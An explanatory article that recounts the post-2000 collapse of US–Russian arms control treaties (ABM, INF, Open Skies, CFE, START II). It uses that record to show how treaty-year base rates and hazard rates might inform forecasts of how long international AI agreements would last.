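# The post-2000 collapse of US–Russian arms control and its weight in forecasts of how long AI agreements will last

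## What is a base rate for treaties, and what did the US–Soviet record look like in 2000?

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states accept limits on the weapons they build, test or deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a long series of them from the 1960s onward, and Russia took over the Soviet obligations after 1991. Neither government formally quit one until 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States then left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, while Russia suspended and later left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. New START, the last treaty that capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it, as Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) recounts.

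Binding international limits on artificial intelligence have no track record yet, so people forecasting how long an AI agreement would last often borrow one from arms control. They then have to decide how much weight to give the decades before 2000, when almost no US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control treaties ended, and how much to give the decades since, when almost all of them did. To do that, they need terms for measuring how long treaties last and a fair picture of the record before the exits began, which is convenient to assess as of 1 January 2000.

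### Counting in treaty-years

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. A forecast starts from the base rate and then adjusts for the details of the new case. For treaties, forecasters usually count exposure in treaty-years, where one treaty-year is one treaty in force for one year. The simple fraction of treaties that have ended can mislead, because a treaty signed last year has had hardly any time to end.

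Four invented treaties illustrate how to estimate a base rate. Treaty A lasted 10 years, until a party withdrew. Treaty B is 20 years old and still in force. Treaty C had a five-year term and ran out on schedule. Treaty D is 15 years old and still in force. Together they account for 50 treaty-years and one withdrawal, so the estimated rate is 1/50, or 2 percent a year. This is the hazard rate, the chance that a treaty still in force ends through withdrawal within the next year.

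Treaties B and D are censored, which means that they are still in force and nobody yet knows their full lifetimes. Their years in force so far should still count in the denominator of the hazard rate. Averaging only the known lifetimes would leave out the long-lived treaties. Because the only withdrawal came at age 10, that average would suggest a hazard of about 10 percent a year, which is five times too high.

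If a treaty's yearly hazard *h* stays constant, the treaty survives one year with probability 1 − *h* and *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ, which is very nearly exp(−*ht*) for small hazards. At 2 percent a year, a treaty has an 82 percent chance of lasting 10 years (exp(−0.2)) and a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 (exp(−0.6)). These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard, but the hazard might change with a treaty's age or with the historical period.

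The estimate also depends on whether Treaty C's scheduled expiry counts as a failure. If it does, the class has two failures in 50 treaty-years, the hazard doubles to 4 percent, and a treaty's chance of lasting 30 years drops from 55 to 30 percent.

### How a treaty ends

Withdrawal is a party's formal exit under a right that the treaty grants. Most US–Soviet arms treaties grant it in nearly the same words, which lawyers call the "supreme interests" clause. The *Interim Agreement* (1972; Federation of American Scientists copy), the first US–Soviet limit on long-range missiles, uses the standard wording. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have "jeopardized its supreme interests". It must give the other side six months' notice and describe the events in that notice.

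The withdrawing party alone decides whether its supreme interests are in danger. The other party gets an explanation and six months' notice, but it cannot veto the withdrawal or challenge it in court. The Interim Agreement set up consultations through a joint commission, but *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a summary by NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, lists no mechanism for dealing with non-compliance. So a government that believed the other side was cheating could complain, tolerate it, or withdraw.

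For a forecaster the notice period is worth something. If neither party has given notice, a treaty with this clause can't end by lawful withdrawal in the next six months. (One of the testing treaties described below has a tighter lock: neither party may leave the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions while its companion on weapon tests remains in force.)

Suspension involves no such wait. A party announces that it will stop carrying out a treaty but doesn't formally leave. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in December 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of agreements, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Russian officials stressed at the time that they were not withdrawing, but Russia stopped accepting inspections and supplying data. It formally withdrew only in November 2023. A forecaster who dates the treaty's failure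 by the formal withdrawal will therefore place it about sixteen years after inspections stopped.

A treaty expires when it ends on a date set in its own text, and it is replaced when a new treaty takes over its job. New START, for example, replaced the 2002 Moscow Treaty when it came into force in 2011, and it would be odd to call that a breakdown. Expiry is harder to classify. START I, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces rather than cap them, expired on 5 December 2009 while negotiators were still working on its successor, which the two presidents signed four months later. The most defensible rule is probably to ask whether the limits continued in some form, though two careful people can apply that rule to the same treaty and disagree.

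### The record on 1 January 2000

The table lists the main agreements a forecaster would have found on that date. Most of the treaty dates come from the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements* and the Congressional Research Service.

| Agreement | Signed | In force from | What it did | Treaty-years by 1 Jan 2000 | Status on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | June 1963 | June 1963 | Direct link between Washington and Moscow | 36.5 | In force |
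| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | May 1972 | Rules for warships and military aircraft that meet at sea | 27.6 | In force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | Froze numbers of long-range missile launchers | 5.0 | Expired Oct 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | Restricted defences against ballistic missiles | 27.2 | In force |
| Launch notification agreement | May 1988 | May 1988 | Advance notice of long-range missile launches | 11.6 | In force |
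| INF Treaty | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 11.6 | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) | July 1974 | Dec 1990 | Capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons | 9.1 | In force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) | May 1976 | Dec 1990 | Applied the same cap to single civil explosions | 9.1 | In force |
| CFE Treaty | Nov 1990 | Nov 1992 | Limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy equipment in Europe | 7.1 | In force |
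| START I | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | Cut each side to 6,000 accountable warheads | 5.1 | In force until at least Dec 2009 |

That comes to about 150 treaty-years without a withdrawal. One agreement had ended, on the date set in its text. A forecaster who put these numbers into the formula would get a withdrawal hazard of zero and a survival probability of 100 percent over any period, which is a reason to doubt the inputs.

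The choice of reference class deserves suspicion because it affects the failure rate. The table keeps to agreements in which Washington and Moscow restrained their own forces or military conduct toward each other. It includes CFE, which had 22 original signatories, because that treaty was a bargain between two blocs. The Defense Department's list also includes the Antarctic Treaty, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and several regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Including those would add treaty-years and lower any failure rate.

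Half of the treaty-years in the table belong to the hotline, Incidents at Sea and launch notification agreements, which limit no weapons. They exist to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, are easy to keep, and have lasted. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, its foreign ministry said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The US State Department made the same commitment and said it would also keep giving notice of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. The Congressional Research Service still listed both commitments in September 2025, and neither government had left the hotline or Incidents at Sea agreements by then. Anyone estimating how long states will tolerate real limits on what they build should probably count these three agreements separately.

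Without them, about 74 treaty-years remain, and the ABM Treaty accounts for more than a third. From October 1977 to June 1988, it was the only arms-limiting treaty in the table that was in force. Counted up to the Soviet Union's dissolution in December 1991, the Cold War record of bilateral weapons limits is roughly 30 treaty-years, almost two-thirds of them from the ABM Treaty.

A sample this small can't rule out a fairly high rate of withdrawal. If the true rate had been 4 percent a year, the chance of seeing no withdrawals in 74 treaty-years would have been exp(−0.04 × 74), or about one in twenty.

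The record also included real achievements. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, by the Department of Defense's count, and the CFE Treaty led to the removal or destruction of more than 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment. The treaties also survived the breakup of the Soviet Union, which left long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries. The United States negotiated a protocol in May 1992 that made all four of them parties to START I. Ukraine's parliament held out for compensation and security assurances until November 1994, and the treaty came into force the next month. In 2000 a forecaster could reasonably have thought that a treaty system that had survived the end of a superpower could survive most other shocks.

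### What counts as success

The absence of withdrawals is a narrow test, and the record looks less clean by others. For example, the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The two governments meant it to last five years while they negotiated a better agreement. They hadn't finished when it expired in October 1977, and they agreed to keep observing its limits in the meantime.

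The successor, SALT II, would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Carter pulled it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, and it never came into force. Both governments still treated its limits as a rough guide. President Reagan, who disliked the treaty, promised in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and in 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled under that policy.

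Reagan gave the policy up on 27 May 1986. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, and of encrypting its test data to impede verification. He said American forces would stay technically within the limits until the air force fitted its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles near the end of the year. A later directive, published as the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, gives Soviet non-compliance as the main reason for the decision. That was surely part of it, but in May Reagan also attacked SALT II as a bad bargain that allowed both sides to build up, so the administration had reasons for leaving unrelated to cheating. The official record is also inconsistent about whether there was cheating, since the Department of Defense now lists both sides as complying with SALT II until 1986.

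A forecaster who codes strictly by legal status would count SALT I as one expiry and leave out SALT II, which never came into force and would have run out at the end of 1985 anyway. In practice, the two countries kept a set of limits for about fourteen years, until one of them abandoned the limits while accusing the other of violations. That ending resembles the INF Treaty's in 2019 much more than the legal coding suggests. For a little over seventeen years, between October 1977 and December 1994, no treaty in force capped either country's long-range nuclear forces.

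The early history of the ABM Treaty, however, suggests that a declared reason to withdraw is not always enough to make a government do it. In May 1972 the American delegation formally stated that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise US supreme interests and would be a basis for leaving the treaty. The five years passed without an agreement, and the United States stayed in for another quarter of a century.

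The two treaties on nuclear testing raise a different difficulty, which is when to start counting how long they lasted. Edward Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that he and his fellow negotiators produced the treaty in five weeks in Moscow in 1974. It took more than sixteen years to come into force, and PNET took more than fourteen. In 1976 each government announced that it would respect the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. But the two sides were to exchange the geological data needed to measure each other's tests only on ratification, so they observed the limit for fourteen years without a means of checking it that their own experts thought essential.

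Accusations predictably followed, because seismologists could estimate the size of a Soviet explosion only within a wide band, and the same data could support an estimate above or below 150 kilotons. American estimates were higher than British ones, which allowed for the harder rock under the Soviet test site, and it took years for the British method to prevail. The negotiators had foreseen some of this trouble, and an understanding attached to the treaty excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Ifft writes that, to his knowledge, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States may have done so by accident. The treaties came into force only after new negotiations had added on-site measurement, which each side tried out at the other's test site in 1988.

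In 2000 the TTBT had been in force for nine years, and nearly twenty-four years had passed since the two sides began to respect its limit. If a forecaster counts the limits that the parties observed, whatever their legal status, the arms-limiting treaties and their informal extensions come to about 98 treaty-years, with one failure, the American decision of 1986. That gives a hazard of about 1 percent a year and about a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years. These figures seem to summarize the period better than a hazard of zero and a 100 percent chance of survival, although they rest on a single event.

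The Soviet Union also violated the ABM Treaty outright. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In the summer of 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. Soviet delegates maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration formally declared it a violation in February 1985. Moscow offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain, and in 1988 General Secretary Gorbachev suggested turning the site into an international space centre. Washington insisted on dismantlement.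 Gorbachev agreed unconditionally in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation".

The Soviet motive for building at Krasnoyarsk remains uncertain. Former Soviet officials have said that they needed to close a gap in their early-warning coverage, and that a lawful site farther north, on permafrost, would have been very expensive. By their account, they knew that Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty but expected the Americans to treat the violation as a technicality. US Defense Department officials believed that the site suited a nationwide defence, but members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it poorly suited to one.

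The treaty survived a violation of one of its central rules at Krasnoyarsk, and the violator eventually backed down. This may be evidence of the treaty's strength, but Koch and colleagues give much of the credit to the change of government in Moscow and point out that the United States did little to back up its threats. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past commitments "an essential prerequisite" for new agreements, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. Koch and colleagues also hold that arms control agreements that were never violated are rare. Their study can't establish how rare, because, as they acknowledge, they chose four cases that all involved cheating. But Krasnoyarsk does show that a treaty can remain in force for six years while one party is violating it, which a count of withdrawals would miss.

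CFE had a milder version of the same problem. Russia was not going to meet the treaty's limits on equipment in its northern and southern border regions by the November 1995 deadline, partly because of the war in Chechnya. In 1996 the parties reduced the area the limits covered. This kept the treaty in force, though whether it was sensible flexibility or a reward for non-compliance depends on one's view of arms control.

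Governments may have stayed in these treaties partly because the treaties required little of them. The Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to make significant changes to the nuclear forces it already planned. A low rate of exit from such agreements is weak evidence of how long more demanding ones will last. The INF Treaty and START I did require major changes, but in 2000 they were only eleven and five years old.

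Finally, a count of treaties in force leaves out those that were signed but never came into force. Before 2000 the two countries signed four agreements to limit their long-range offensive forces: SALT I, SALT II, START I and START II. Only SALT I and START I had come into force. The chance that limits signed today will still bind in ten years is the chance that they take effect multiplied by the chance that they then survive, and the table covers only survival.

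On 1 January 2000, several signed arms control agreements had not entered into force. Russia had not ratified Open Skies, signed in 1992. NATO members were declining to ratify a 1999 update of CFE until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The US Senate had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty less than three months earlier, by 51 votes to 48. The Russian parliament had not yet approved START II, signed in 1993, and did so later in 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty stayed in place. By then, three successive US presidents had struggled to reconcile the ABM Treaty with their plans for missile defence.

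## How did the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties end?

For each treaty that ended after 2000, a forecaster needs at least a date and a reason. The ABM Treaty is the easiest case because the United States gave both in writing. The later endings are harder to date and explain, because in some of them the limits stopped working years before the treaty ended, and the two governments still disagree about who violated which terms.

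### The ABM Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each, Moscow for the Soviet Union and a silo field for the United States. Article V banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, and Article IX banned stationing missile defences abroad. These limits were meant to slow the race in offensive weapons, as the preamble briefly states, because a country that fears its missiles won't get through will build more of them.

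By the late 1990s the United States was planning a national missile defence that would have exceeded these terms. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty, which Article XIV permits if both sides agree. Russia refused any change. It called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability and warned that the limits on offensive weapons could collapse without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*.

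President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, wanted to move beyond the ABM Treaty, and his administration repeatedly proposed that the two countries leave it together. By his own account, President Putin declined. His statement is in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, which Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Sergey Lavrov (2001), sent to the Secretary-General. Putin also told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been ready to be flexible about amendments but that "nothing specific was given to us", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin takes high road over ABM pact withdrawal*. This claim is hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier refusal to change anything, and Putin had nothing to lose by making it after Washington had made its decision. Still, it leaves open whether the two countries could have agreed on a modified treaty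 in 2001.

The American ambassador delivered notice of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 13 December 2001, at 4:30 a.m. Washington time. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had signed documents in 1997 tying them to the treaty, received notice a few hours later, according to Kellerhals, a writer for the US government's news service.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces the text of the notice, which follows the "supreme interests" clause step by step. To show extraordinary events, the State Department wrote that several states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they would use them against the United States, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that the United States had to build defences that the treaty forbade.

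Russia did none of the things on that list. Bush made a point of praising relations with Moscow and called the treaty a vestige of the Cold War. He also invoked the attacks of 11 September, three months earlier, which showed that some groups would kill Americans in large numbers if they could. But the attackers had used airliners, and the missile defence programme was older than the attacks. The withdrawal is a useful case for anyone who expects treaties to fail mainly through cheating, since the United States left a treaty that Russia was keeping because of a threat from third countries.

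Putin responded mildly, calling the decision "mistaken" but saying that it didn't threaten Russia, which had long been able to get through a missile defence. He asked for a legally binding agreement to cut each side's long-range arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads, and warned against leaving a "legal vacuum". The White House published *U.S. Welcomes Russia's Response to Decision on ABM Treaty* (2001) the same day.

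The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after the notice. Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May. It required each side to cut its deployed warheads to 1,700–2,200 by the end of 2012, but did not limit missile defence. Bush had originally meant to make his cuts without a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the formal document to Russian insistence. Either side could leave the Moscow Treaty with three months' notice, instead of the six required by the ABM Treaty, and without naming any extraordinary event.

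Russia's calm in December 2001, when the United States announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty, was a poor guide to how it would treat the exit later. Even in 2003 an observer could have concluded that the exit had done little harm. The United States began installing interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and by 2007 it was planning to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, which Article IX of the treaty would have prohibited. Putin responded by threatening to leave the INF Treaty so that Russia could build missiles with the range to hit those sites. In March 2018 he presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal of 2002. How far the withdrawal led Russia to build them is open to argument, because a government that wants new weapons will look for a grievance to justify them.

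### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, and had no end date. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. Each side inspected the other's sites until May 2001, when the treaty's inspection period expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. After that, each government had to detect any cheating from a distance.

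Two details of the treaty's text made that difficult. Article VII defines a cruise missile's range as the farthest it can fly before its fuel runs out. An observer can't determine this from a single flight, because the missile can turn or come down early. The treaty also let each side test naval and air-launched missiles on land if it fired them from a fixed launcher used only for testing.

In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had used that second rule to hide a new missile, the 9M729. By his account Russia began developing it in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval weapon, and then less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched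 missile with a forbidden range.

The tests began in 2008, but the United States took years to respond. The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in May 2013, briefed its NATO allies in January 2014 and published a formal finding of violation that July. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to get New START through the Senate in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in 2015 that the government had known about the tests in 2008 but had worked out only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Coats's account of the two kinds of test makes her explanation plausible, though there may have been a political motive as well.

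Russia denied the allegations and complained that the Americans gave no details. The State Department replied that it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved. The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, could discuss a complaint but had no power to rule on it. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute. Russia apparently began deploying the missile in December 2016, between the two meetings.

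When the United States published the missile's name, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it broke the INF Treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgrade of a short-range system and said it had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017. American officials reported a maximum range of 2,500 km, and Western officials counted four battalions with nearly 100 missiles by January 2019, according to Chin in *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*.

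Outsiders can't fully check the American case because the underlying data remain secret, but the violation seems very likely. Two administrations that agreed on little else reached the same finding, and Russia didn't admit that the missile existed until the United States had named it. Ryabkov's figure of under 480 km for one flight doesn't rule out a violation, because a missile's range under Article VII is how far it can fly.

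Russia had accusations of its own, and three of them recur:

- American target missiles, which the United States fired to test its defences, flew to forbidden ranges. One of them, the Hera, used motors from an old long-range missile and flew about 1,000 km.
- Armed drones were, in effect, ground-launched cruise missiles. Lavrov, by now foreign minister, dated this breach to 1999, in remarks quoted by ASIL, the American Society of International Law.
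- The missile defence site in Romania, operational since May 2016, used the US Navy's Mk-41 launcher, which on ships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The United States rejected all three Russian complaints. On target missiles it had a decent textual argument, because the treaty covers "weapon-delivery vehicles" and a target delivers no weapon. The launcher complaint was harder to dismiss. Under the treaty, one test of a forbidden missile from a ground launcher would have made every launcher of that type illegal, and the US held that no such test had taken place. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the US fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk-41. The test showed that the Russian worry had some technical basis, though it didn't prove that the site in Romania could have fired such a missile with the equipment it had.

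For several years the United States complained about Russia's violation of the INF treaty but stayed in it. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", though he thought it could erode arms control as a whole if it went unanswered. In December 2017 the administration announced a strategy of diplomacy, sanctions on the companies involved and research on an American missile. The research would comply with the treaty, and the administration would end all the pressure if Russia returned to compliance. A senior American diplomat called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability".

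Ten months later, on 20 October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave. He cited the Russian violation and also China, which had never been a party and was building up missiles that the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. Russia could in theory have resolved the first complaint by destroying the 9M729, but it could do nothing about China's missiles. Russia's defence minister had made a similar complaint in 2007, when he told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments jointly backed a proposal to open the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined.

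Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" of the INF Treaty on 4 December 2018 and gave it 60 days to comply. Under the law of treaties, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other party stop meeting its own obligations. At a last meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its short range if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles. The American delegation refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

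The American refusal had some merit. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, pointed out that looking at a parked missile doesn't tell an inspector how far it can fly. Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés on 23 January, but American and other NATO officials stayed away. The American demand, however, required Russia to destroy a deployed weapon and in effect confess to a decade of lying, with no concession in return. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* judges that neither government seriously tried to save the treaty after October 2018.

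On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV of the INF Treaty and suspended its own obligations because of the Russian breach. The Congressional Research Service says Putin announced a Russian suspension the same day, while ASIL dates the announcement to 4 February. Putin also ordered the defence ministry to start work on a land-based version of the Kalibr naval missile and on new supersonic missiles for land launchers, according to *Russia’s game of shadows around the INF* (2019), by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

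So the six months' notice protected the INF Treaty's limits much less than the text of the clause suggests. The treaty remained in force until 2 August 2019, but the two governments suspended it within days of each other in early February, and from then on neither considered itself bound by the limits. A forecaster who relies on a notice period should check whether the parties can suspend the agreement during it.

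When the INF Treaty ended, Pompeo wrote that Russia bore "sole responsibility", and the Russian foreign ministry confirmed that the treaty had ended at the initiative of the United States. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported both statements in *Pompeo says US quits INF Treaty* (2019). Pompeo was referring to the breach of the treaty, while the ministry was referring to the legal act of ending it. A database of treaty endings with a single column for "party responsible" could record only one of the two countries.

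The INF Treaty's end date also depends on which event is counted as the end. Russia had been testing the missile since 2008, deployed it around the end of 2016, and stopped acknowledging the treaty's limits in February 2019. Russia was therefore probably violating the treaty for most of its last decade in force, longer than the Soviet Union had violated the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. Unlike the Soviet Union in that dispute, Russia didn't back down.

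Putin then tried to preserve part of the arrangement by declaring that Russia wouldn't deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. He invited the United States to do the same. NATO members rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 and so was breaking its promise from the start (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). NATO's defence ministers had already said in June 2019 that they had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, but this didn't rule out conventional ones.

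Russia later improved its offer a little. In October 2020 it proposed letting inspectors confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russians could inspect the launchers in Romania and Poland. This was close to the trade the Americans had refused in Geneva. In December 2021 Russia proposed that neither country station such missiles where they could reach the other's territory, and in January 2022 the United States said it was willing to begin talks on restrictions. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the United States broke off the discussions.

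Both sides followed with deployments. In 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a new ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises. That summer the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany, and Putin threatened to drop the moratorium in response, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate and shorter range missiles* (2025). In November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The Typhon went to Australia in July 2025, and Germany said it wanted to buy Typhon launchers.

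TASS reported that on 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. Three days earlier Putin had said that the Oreshnik was in serial production, and Belarus was preparing to host it. The moratorium had formally lasted six years. Nobody verified it, the other side never accepted it, and by most Western accounts Russia had never kept it, so it hardly belongs in a count of agreements. But its end removed the last declared restraint on weapons that the two countries had once destroyed in the thousands.

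### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies gave its members the right to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs, so that each could check whether its neighbours were preparing an attack. It didn't limit weapons. NATO countries and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed it in March 1992. It came into force on 1 January 2002, after Russia ratified it, and eventually had 34 members.

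Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country planning a flight gave at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived. The host inspected the plane and its cameras, agreed on the route with the visitors, and sent officers along on the flight. The treaty capped the resolution of ordinary photographs at 30 cm, good enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could obtain copies. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, up to 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Each country's whole territory was open to these flights. A host could object on grounds of flight safety, but it couldn't close an area because something secret was there.

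Because the United States had satellites, it needed the images from Open Skies flights less than its allies did. For many smaller members, the flights provided the only overhead images of Russian forces that they could collect themselves and show in public.

Two disputes with Russia over the Open Skies Treaty ran for years. The first concerned Kaliningrad, where Russia keeps a large garrison and short-range missiles. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights to 500 km over the territory. It said that an earlier Polish flight had zigzagged over the area for so long that it disrupted civil air traffic. The United States answered that the treaty sets maximum distances for flights from each airfield and does not let a country set a lower limit for a sensitive region. A 500 km flight can still cover much of the small territory, but observers must choose which part.

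The second dispute came out of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. The treaty bars flights within 10 km of the border of a non-member country. After the war Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, and it then refused flights within 10 km of their borders. Almost every other member considered the regions part of Georgia, which belonged to the treaty, so they held that the rule didn't apply. Neither side could easily give way without seeming to concede the regions' status. In 2018 a related quarrel over a Russian flight across Georgia blocked agreement on the year's schedule, and no regular flights took place that year.

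The United States retaliated within the Open Skies Treaty before leaving it. In 2017 it announced limits on Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. In September 2019 Russia refused to let a flight pass over a large military exercise, the kind of activity the treaty was meant to reveal. But in early 2020 it allowed a flight over Kaliningrad that slightly exceeded its own 500 km limit.

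On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It cited Russia's restrictions on treaty flights and argued that Russia was using its own flights to photograph American infrastructure for possible attack. Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Several European governments shared the complaints about Russia but regretted the decision and said they would stay. Congress had passed a law the previous December requiring 120 days' warning before any such notice, but the administration didn't comply. The exit took effect on 22 November, according to the Congressional Research Service, less than three weeks after Trump lost the presidential election.

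Russia stayed for another year and bargained. It asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they wouldn't pass their pictures of Russia to the United States, and that they would still let Russia fly over American bases in Europe. Its concern seemed reasonable, since the United States could otherwise have kept getting pictures of Russia through its allies while closing its own territory to Russian flights. The allies didn't give the guarantees Russia wanted. In January 2021, five days before Joe Biden took office, Russia announced that it was preparing to leave.

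Biden had criticised Trump's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty during the campaign, so a US return seemed plausible. In late May 2021, however, his administration told Russia that it wouldn't rejoin, citing Russian non-compliance. Putin signed the law on withdrawal on 7 June, Russia gave notice on 18 June, and it left the treaty on 18 December 2021.

The Open Skies Treaty remains in force among its other members, some of which still conduct observation flights. A data set that records only whether a treaty exists would therefore count it as surviving, even though it ended as an arrangement between Russia and the West in 2021. Up to 2000, the agreements that limited no weapons held up best, but the fate of Open Skies weakens the inference that such agreements are more durable. The hotline requires almost nothing of either country, whereas Open Skies required them to let foreign military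 aircraft photograph their bases, which proved nearly as contentious as giving up missiles.

### The other losses

START II would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one. The Russian parliament approved it on 14 April 2000, in a law that listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the events that would entitle Russia to leave (text in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). Russia also wanted the United States to ratify a set of 1997 agreements on missile defence before the treaty took effect, but the United States never did. On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer felt bound by its duty as a signatory to avoid defeating the purpose of START II.

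A count of treaties in force omits START II, but its loss left Russia free to deploy the Yars, a land-based missile with several warheads, which the treaty would have forbidden. START II is also the clearest example in the record of one treaty ending because another did, in this case the ABM Treaty. An analyst who treats the two endings as independent will overstate the amount of evidence.

Russia's exit from the CFE Treaty began in July 2007, when Putin gave 150 days' notice that Russia would suspend its participation in December. The treaty has no clause on suspension, so Russia used the notice period for withdrawal. Putin objected to NATO members' refusal to ratify the 1999 update, to the alliance's expansion and to American plans for bases near the Black Sea. The United States and its allies kept sending Russia their data until November 2011, although they had received none in return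 for nearly four years. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and the treaty itself on 7 November 2023. NATO members suspended their own participation the same day.

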